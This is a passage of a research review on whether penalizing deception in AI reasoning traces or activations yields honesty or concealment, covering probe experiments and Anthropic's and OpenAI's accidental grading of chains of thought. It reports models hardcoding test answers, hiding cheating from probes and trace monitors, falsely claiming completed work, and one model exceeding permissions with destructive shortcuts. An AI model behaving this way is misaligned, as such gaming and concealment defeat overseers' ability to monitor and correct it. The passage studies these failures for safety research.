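| Category | What the model writes | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A general solution | Does not flag it | Does not flag it |
| Blatant deception | A hardcoded answer | Flags it | Flags it |
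| Obfuscated activations | A hardcoded answer | Does not flag it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated policy | A hardcoded answer, usually with a justification | Does not flag it | Does not flag it |

The check against the original model shows whether training changed the model's activations or its behaviour. If the probe still detects the hardcoding from the original model's activations, the text is no better disguised than before, and the probe misses it in the trained model only because that model now represents the same text differently. If the probe doesn't detect it from either model's activations, the trained model has learned to write different text. In both cases, the held-out tests show that the answer is hardcoded.

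Obfuscated activations appeared with or without a probe penalty, and obfuscated policies appeared when the researchers added one. As they strengthened the probe and KL penalties, more of the trained models were honest. With $\beta = 0.1$, training with the probe reliably produced honest models.

The category of obfuscated policies can include responses that openly disclose the cheating. Gemma-3-12B-IT hardcodes an answer and then praises it at length, and Gemma-3-27B-IT argues that hardcoding is acceptable for a simple task. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct tells the user that its function is a hack that will pass only one test. That response still exploits the reward, but it hardly deceives anyone, so the probe is arguably right not to flag it. By contrast, when the coding experiments penalized the trace, models kept cheating but stopped admitting it. A penalty on deception at least lets a model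 cheat openly, which a user would much prefer to an undisclosed hack.

### Whether the penalty changes the activations

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probe penalty encourages only obfuscated policies, while obfuscated activations come from drift in the model's representations during reinforcement learning. They support this with the runs without the penalty and a theoretical argument about policy gradient methods, which include GRPO.

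The argument is easiest to see by differentiating the reward. Let $r$ be the task reward, $\pi$ the model's probability of a response, $\theta$ the model's weights and $d_\theta$ the probe's score, which depends on the weights because the activations do. Leaving out the KL penalty, the full gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r - \alpha d_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \alpha d_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta d_\theta\big]$$

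A policy gradient method treats the probe's score as a fixed number and computes only the gradient term with $\log \pi$, which makes low-scoring responses more likely. It leaves out the term with $\nabla_\theta d_\theta$, which would change the weights so that the same response got a lower score. At any point in training, identical responses to the same prompt have identical activations and scores, so the reward can't favour one set of activations over another for the same text.

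Drift can be large even without a penalty. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites a result from the *Atlas* in which the probes' average AUC on material outside the coding task fell to 37.6% across four models after training that never penalized them. An AUC below 50% means the probes tended to score honest text as more deceptive than deceptive text. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the drift as a change of belief. A model rewarded for hardcoding may come to treat a hardcoded answer as a proper solution. It then isn't lying when it says it responded truthfully, so "obfuscated" is a misleading word for that case.

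Jayabahu shows why a failing probe is weak evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth. In his experiments, a model learns to report a number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the number the model is supposed to report are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations might track either. With a Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUC of 0.6% on the rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 100% on the same activations, so they still encoded the true number. However, this second probe had more training examples, and the prompt stated the number, which makes the truth unusually easy to recover. Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity explains the failures in the *Atlas*.

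Wong and colleagues pose the stronger challenge to the *Atlas*. Their monitors in the coding task included activation probes as well as language models, and they scored each response with both the trained and the original model's activations. Early in training, the model cheated in ways the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, the trained model's activations began to give lower scores than the original model's for the same text. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to change its activations.

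The drift alone wouldn't show that the penalty caused it, since the *Atlas* found drift without any penalty. The comparison with screening, which drops flagged responses from the policy update instead of penalizing them, is more convincing. Some of the screened models still learned to cheat, but their activations did not drift away from the probe, as they should have if reinforcement learning on cheating were enough to cause the drift. Across the probe experiments, models also tended to drift more when a larger share of the reward came from the monitor, though the correlation was weak ($r = -0.24$, where a more negative drift means a lower score).

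The two results may be compatible. The reward can't select activations directly, but every update that makes low-scoring text more likely also changes weights that affect the activations of other text. Some of those changes might lower the probe's score, particularly when the KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point is weak. Wong and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001, a hundredth of the value at which the *Atlas* reliably found honest models. The two studies also used different models, tasks and reward scales, so nobody has shown that the KL weight accounts for the disagreement.

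### When the penalty produced honest models

An invented example shows why the two penalties work together. Suppose a model can't solve an exercise. Before training, it fails honestly in about 99% of its responses and hardcodes the answer plainly in 1%. In one response in a million, it hardcodes the answer in a way the probe misses. Passing the test earns 1 point, and the probe penalty takes away 1 point when it applies.

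With the reward $R$ in place of the advantage, Mroueh's formula for the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the following shares.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Probe penalty | Honest failure | Plain hardcoding | Hardcoding the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 97% | 1% | 2% |
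| 0.02 | None | Almost 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 1 point | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The probe penalty makes the model honest when the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1, but when $\beta$ is 0.02, the model nearly always hardcodes and the probe never flags it. The KL weight matters because responses that get past the probe are very rare in the original model. One point of reward multiplies their probability by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, which is not enough to make them common, and by about $5 \times 10^{21}$ when $\beta$ is 0.02.

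Cundy and Gleave, two researchers from the *Atlas* team, had found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, reported in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions where a lie contradicted information in the prompt. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector always read the original model's activations, so the trained model could not evade it by changing its own activations.

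If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, and the model doesn't adapt to it, the average reward for lying is

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

On average, a lie earns less than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But models trained with GRPO still lied in over 85% of responses when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. Like the models that Wong and colleagues trained, they had probably learned what the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies.

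The KL weight ($\beta$) mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of responses were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the rate of lying approached zero as $\beta$ increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, $\beta$ made much less difference. Models trained with DPO, which uses a fixed set of responses, also lied less, in under 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. These models don't sample new responses during training, so they have less opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

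By these standards, Wong and colleagues' coding experiment had poor conditions for honesty. The KL weight was low, and the probe caught only 51% of the cheating when tested on responses from models that had already learned to cheat. Most runs with the ordinary probe penalty ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than before training. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. So a stronger penalty is not always safer, although it led to more honest models in the *Atlas*.

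A probe trained on examples of cheating from three earlier runs of the same experiment worked better than the ordinary probe. It suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in runs with new random seeds, though with the new seeds the activations drifted as much as with the ordinary probe. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) takes a gentler approach, reducing the advantage of a high-reward response when its activations resemble those for taking shortcuts. It reports that this suppresses cheating more robustly than adjusting the activations while the model writes.

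In the *Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their honest models performed comparably on the task to models trained without the incentive to hardcode. This is a demanding comparison, because the models without that incentive could improve only by solving the exercises. Wong and colleagues, however, found that none of their methods fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance.

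An experiment at one setting can't show what effect penalties have in general. In the invented example, a researcher who tried only $\beta = 0.02$ would conclude that penalties lead to concealment, while one who tried only $\beta = 0.1$ would conclude that they lead to honesty. The effect of penalizing false claims in traces could also depend on the setting. Most of the reported experiments on factual questions use a single combination of penalty and KL weight, so their results might change at another setting.

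A strong KL penalty may also help less with facts than with code. It keeps a model close to the original, which is useful when the original rarely misbehaves. But if the original already invents most of its answers to difficult factual questions, as the untrained models did in KnowRL, the penalty would preserve that fabrication too.

### Probes for invented facts

A deception probe may not react to honest mistakes, so some researchers instead train probes on claims that a stronger model has checked. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, label claims in long answers as supported or hallucinated. They then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma-3-12B-IT's activations.

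When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Other probes then rewarded good retractions and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations.

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on keeping the probes in use after training and inserting the corrections into the answer. Without the probes and corrections, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made almost the same number of claims per answer (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests that the model had not learned to evade them.

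The 10% is small, but it is directly relevant to the causal hypothesis. Training rewarded the model only for how it dealt with flagged claims in a separate exchange, yet its ordinary answers became somewhat more accurate. A habit learned in one kind of text therefore carried over to another, which must also happen if correcting false claims in traces is to reduce fabricated answers. However, the model wrote no trace, and the evaluation used the same grader that had labelled the training data.

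Wong and colleagues had worse results with a hallucination probe in their biography task, where they had doubled the weight of the reward for detail to create an incentive to hallucinate. The table shows how detailed the biographies were and what share of their claims a checker could confirm from the start of the subject's Wikipedia article.

| Training | Detail score (0 to 1) | Share of claims supported |
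|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Normal weight on detail, no monitor | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, best probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, best language-model judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The best version of the probe had almost no effect. It caught 68% of the hallucinated biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hallucinate. Restoring the reward's normal weight on detail worked better than even the best judge and required no detector. When the reward encourages fabrication, changing the reward is a more direct remedy than adding a detector.

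### What limits these results

The *Atlas* covers one kind of deception in short coding exercises, where a single line can be enough to cheat. A probe that works there may not recognize other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes designed for 16 types of deception and found that the matching probe was among the three best for only 8 of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that simpler kinds of deception probably rely on separate mechanisms, with no shared signal that a detector could always find.

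The experiments also require a way to know the truth without the probe. Without the held-out tests, an honest model and a model with an obfuscated policy would look the same in the *Atlas*, because the probe flags neither. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that developers need proper validation to rule out an obfuscated policy. For factual questions, that validation would have to include checking answers against reliable sources and testing related facts, such as the series of cities around Rome's latitude.

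## Production models whose traces were graded by accident

Most experiments so far have used small open models. There is less evidence about large commercial models, partly because their developers usually try not to grade traces. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally graded traces while training models they later released. In each case, a grader meant to score only the response could also read the trace, so the trace could affect the reward.

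### Why the accidents are hard to interpret

These cases are observational, because nobody chose at random which models or tasks would have their traces graded. At Anthropic, whether traces were graded depended on the type of task. Affected models also differ from unaffected ones in size, data and the rest of their training. If an affected model fabricates less, the grading of its traces is only one possible reason.

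The graders weren't looking for false claims either. A grader that scores helpfulness might give a higher score to a trace that confidently puts Rome at 47 degrees latitude than to one that says "Rome is at about 42 degrees, but I'm not sure". Another grader might detect the error and mark the confident trace down. It's therefore uncertain whether the grading encouraged false claims or discouraged them.

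The first possibility is realistic. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor did not reliably detect wrong answers stated so confidently that a grader accepts them. If the grader also reads the trace, the model has more text in which to persuade it.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic (2025) stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In an April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed two exceptions to this practice. Filters with access to the traces had helped select some supervised fine-tuning examples, and a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task).

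The error affected three kinds of tasks: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and math problems. In some cases the traces reached preference models, which score how good a response seems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether it had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets.

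Anthropic also reported that the model solved mathematics problems as well as before when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. The paraphrase should have destroyed any information hidden in the exact choice of words, so the result rules out that kind of damage in mathematics. The test can't detect a belief that the model leaves out of the trace. Anthropic argues that a model can do only limited reasoning about things it doesn't write down. This offers some reassurance about complicated plans, but much less about recalled facts, which need little reasoning.

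Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, criticized Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which lists two earlier incidents. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6 to graders, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen traces from Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

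Redwood estimated that one person should have needed a few hours of work to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that setting up a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of weeks. Its suggestions included inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders receive, and rewriting the trace while keeping everything else the same to see whether the reward changes. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the problem and noted that Anthropic's safety claims do not rely much on monitoring traces.

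In August 2026, Anthropic published revised estimates in its next Risk Report. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* and notes that they are lower bounds. The last column below shows the probability that an audit of 100 random episodes would find at least one exposed trace.

| Model | Training episodes with exposed traces | Chance that an audit of 100 finds one |
|---|---|---|
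| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |

The audit would almost certainly have caught the error in Mythos Preview but probably missed it in Opus 4.6. Redwood seems to have assumed that the 8% figure applied to both models, so its estimate of a few hours was probably too optimistic for Opus 4.6.

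Anthropic admitted that it had repeatedly found more of these leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosures, the company's new safeguards hide traces from graders by default and include tripwires. Webull reported that Anthropic aims to reduce exposure to below 0.1% of episodes.

The August report also contained some evidence of harm. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview, which had the highest exposure, was noticeably better at hiding its misbehaviour from a monitor that could read its trace. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic believes the exposure made the model substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no evidence that the traces became less faithful.

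This is what we would expect if grading traces teaches concealment, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may simply be better at keeping a secret. Comparing Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 would be more informative, because Mythos 5 had about half the exposure and was closer to it in capability.

Accidental grading may not be the main pressure on Claude's traces. In Redwood Research's post, one author guesses that Claude models write less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because of other parts of their training. Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its trace and its answer, so rewards for good answers may shape both.

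### How developers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a trace what the model did and why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) announced a set of tests for it that December. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, divide the tests into three types, which simple examples can illustrate:

- An intervention test changes the prompt and asks whether the trace reveals the effect. An evaluator might add a note that a teacher believes New York lies farther north than Rome. If the model then switches its answer to New York, the monitor should be able to tell from the trace that the note was the reason.
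- A process test asks whether the trace reveals how the model reached its answer. Suppose a puzzle has two valid answers and each requires a different method. The evaluator knows the method from the answer, and the monitor has to identify it from the trace.
- An outcome-property test asks whether the trace reveals something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The evaluator can check this by running other tests that the model never saw.

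Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets, along with code for a score called g-mean². The g-mean is the geometric mean of two rates, so its square is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

If a monitor catches 90% of cheating programs and clears 80% of honest ones, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores zero because it clears no honest ones.

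The release also included a filter to reduce noise in intervention tests. A model's answers vary between attempts, so an answer may change after an intervention purely by chance. If evaluators keep only the questions where the intervention seemed to matter most, they will keep some of these chance changes too. The filter uses cross-fitting, which generally avoids this by using one set of responses to choose the questions and another to measure the effect.

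None of these tests measures whether the trace is true. A model could write that Rome is at 47 degrees, base its answer on that figure and get a perfect score, because its trace shows how it reached the answer. If the teacher's note had instead favoured Rome, a model could give the correct 42 in its trace and still score badly because it chose Rome on account of the note without saying so. Stable monitorability is therefore no evidence that a model makes fewer or more false claims.

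### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces free of this pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect trace grading automatically, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publishing them.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders had access to the reasoning traces in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. These graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores, which influenced the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used one of these graders on 1.5% of the responses, though Redwood could not tell whether this was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only part of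 it. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the trace changed the graders' scores. Graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI then tracked the models' monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

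OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces to see how much grading it took to change them. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability.

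Redwood mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its main objection was that OpenAI's tests could miss a small but important effect.

Redwood described a hypothetical model that mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected traces, where the grader lowers its reward only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing anything else. The penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all training responses, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high, which appears to be a slip.) The monitorability score would barely change. If a monitor catches 90% of all cases and then misses every case in a group that makes up 0.1% of them, its detection rate falls only to 89.9%.

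Even a tiny share can be a lot of training at this scale. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected graders scored 1.5% of them, and seeing the trace changed the score 1% of the time, the change would affect

$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^9$$

tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out a 1% difference, because small changes in the prompt might produce a larger one. Redwood suspected that even this much training could exceed the amount in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. It still thought it unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that the accident had taught the models to suppress signs of power-seeking or similar goals.

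OpenAI added answers to the most important questions in Redwood's comments. Its staff told Redwood that they considered the power-seeking example unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Redwood therefore found the conclusion reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI to report fairly, but not convincing for anyone who suspects selective reporting. Redwood also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, since models may learn to write uninformative traces from the outputs of earlier models, or through the spillover from penalized answers described above.

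### The missing comparison of fabricated answers

No developer appears to have published a comparison of how often affected and unaffected models fabricate answers. OpenAI is in the best position to make one, because it trained GPT-5.4 Instant twice, the second time presumably with the error fixed. It could give both versions the same factual questions and count each version's right answers, fabricated answers and abstentions.

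That comparison would control for far more than one between two different products, but it would probably find little difference. OpenAI's evidence that seeing the trace barely changed the graders' scores is reassuring about monitorability, but it also means the graders can hardly have penalized false claims in the traces much. If the two versions fabricated equally often, that would be almost no evidence about the effect of a deliberate penalty on false claims.

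Anthropic could instead compare kinds of task, because it exposed traces in only three. If grading traces affected fabrication, the fabrication rate should have changed more between model versions on those three than on others, such as ordinary programming. A reader of Redwood's post on Anthropic suggested a similar comparison for how well the model can control what it writes in its trace. Training data for the three kinds of task may also have changed between versions, so comparing tasks would be weaker evidence than repeating a training run.

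### Policies on grading traces and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI avoids grading traces because a penalized model learned to hide its cheating in the company's coding experiment described earlier. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research program. Penalizing false claims in traces would presumably conflict with the policy of not grading them, even though the penalty would be meant to improve accuracy, not to suppress admissions.

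Anthropic says that, apart from the exceptions described above, it does not train against monitors that read traces or activations. It does use what monitors find to decide what to fix. For example, after Mythos Preview exceeded its permissions and took destructive shortcuts during early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized those actions. The reward on these tasks depended only on avoiding the bad behaviour, not on completing the task, so the model had no incentive to misbehave more covertly. This removes the conflict between rewards that led models in the coding experiments to hide their cheating. Removing that conflict is harder for factual questions, where developers also want to reward right answers.

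A model's reasoning traces can be uninformative even if they were never graded during training. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

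OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were instructed to. It saw no evidence that they concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Recalling a fact is one such task.

The decline has possible explanations other than grading. Forkast links it to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more of its computation without writing it out. Forkast also reports that trace controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace, rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Forkast presents the rise as an improvement, but it is a drawback for monitoring, because a model that can shape its trace on request may also be able to hide something in it.

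According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the analyst firm Futurum Group's summary of the system card, Astra falsely claimed to have completed work much less often than Sol. It also produced about half as many serious misalignment flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Its traces were shorter and more compressed, which left monitors less to examine.

One kind of fabricated answer became rarer and traces became less informative, but there is no sign that trace grading caused either change. If the system that flagged Astra's misbehaviour relied on traces, flags may have dropped partly because the traces revealed less and the system missed more.

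### Weighing accuracy against monitorability

Suppose a model falsely claims to have completed its work in 2% of tasks, and a monitor that reads the trace catches 95% of these claims. The user then receives an undetected false claim in 0.1% of tasks. Now suppose a trace penalty halves the rate of false claims but makes the trace useless, so that the monitor catches only 60%:

$$\text{before: } 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001 \qquad \text{after: } 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.004$$

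The model makes half as many false claims, but four times as many go undetected. The penalty would have to reduce false claims to 0.25% of tasks, an eightfold drop, to keep the undetected share the same. OpenAI measured the detection rates of 95% and 60% for cheating on coding tests, with and without access to traces, so they may not apply to other kinds of fabrication.

Informative traces matter less for simple facts, because anyone can check an answer such as Rome's latitude against a reliable source. A penalty that halved the number of wrong latitudes might therefore be worthwhile even if it made the traces less informative. Invented actions are also easy to check when a log records which tests the model ran. The trace is most valuable when there is no source or log to check, such as when a model gives a false reason for recommending one treatment over another.

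Developers also use traces to find out why a model went wrong. A false latitude in the trace can show them that a wrong answer about Rome and Milan came from bad recall rather than a mistake in comparing the two latitudes. If a penalty teaches the model to leave the figure out instead of correcting it, the answer is still wrong and its cause is harder to find.
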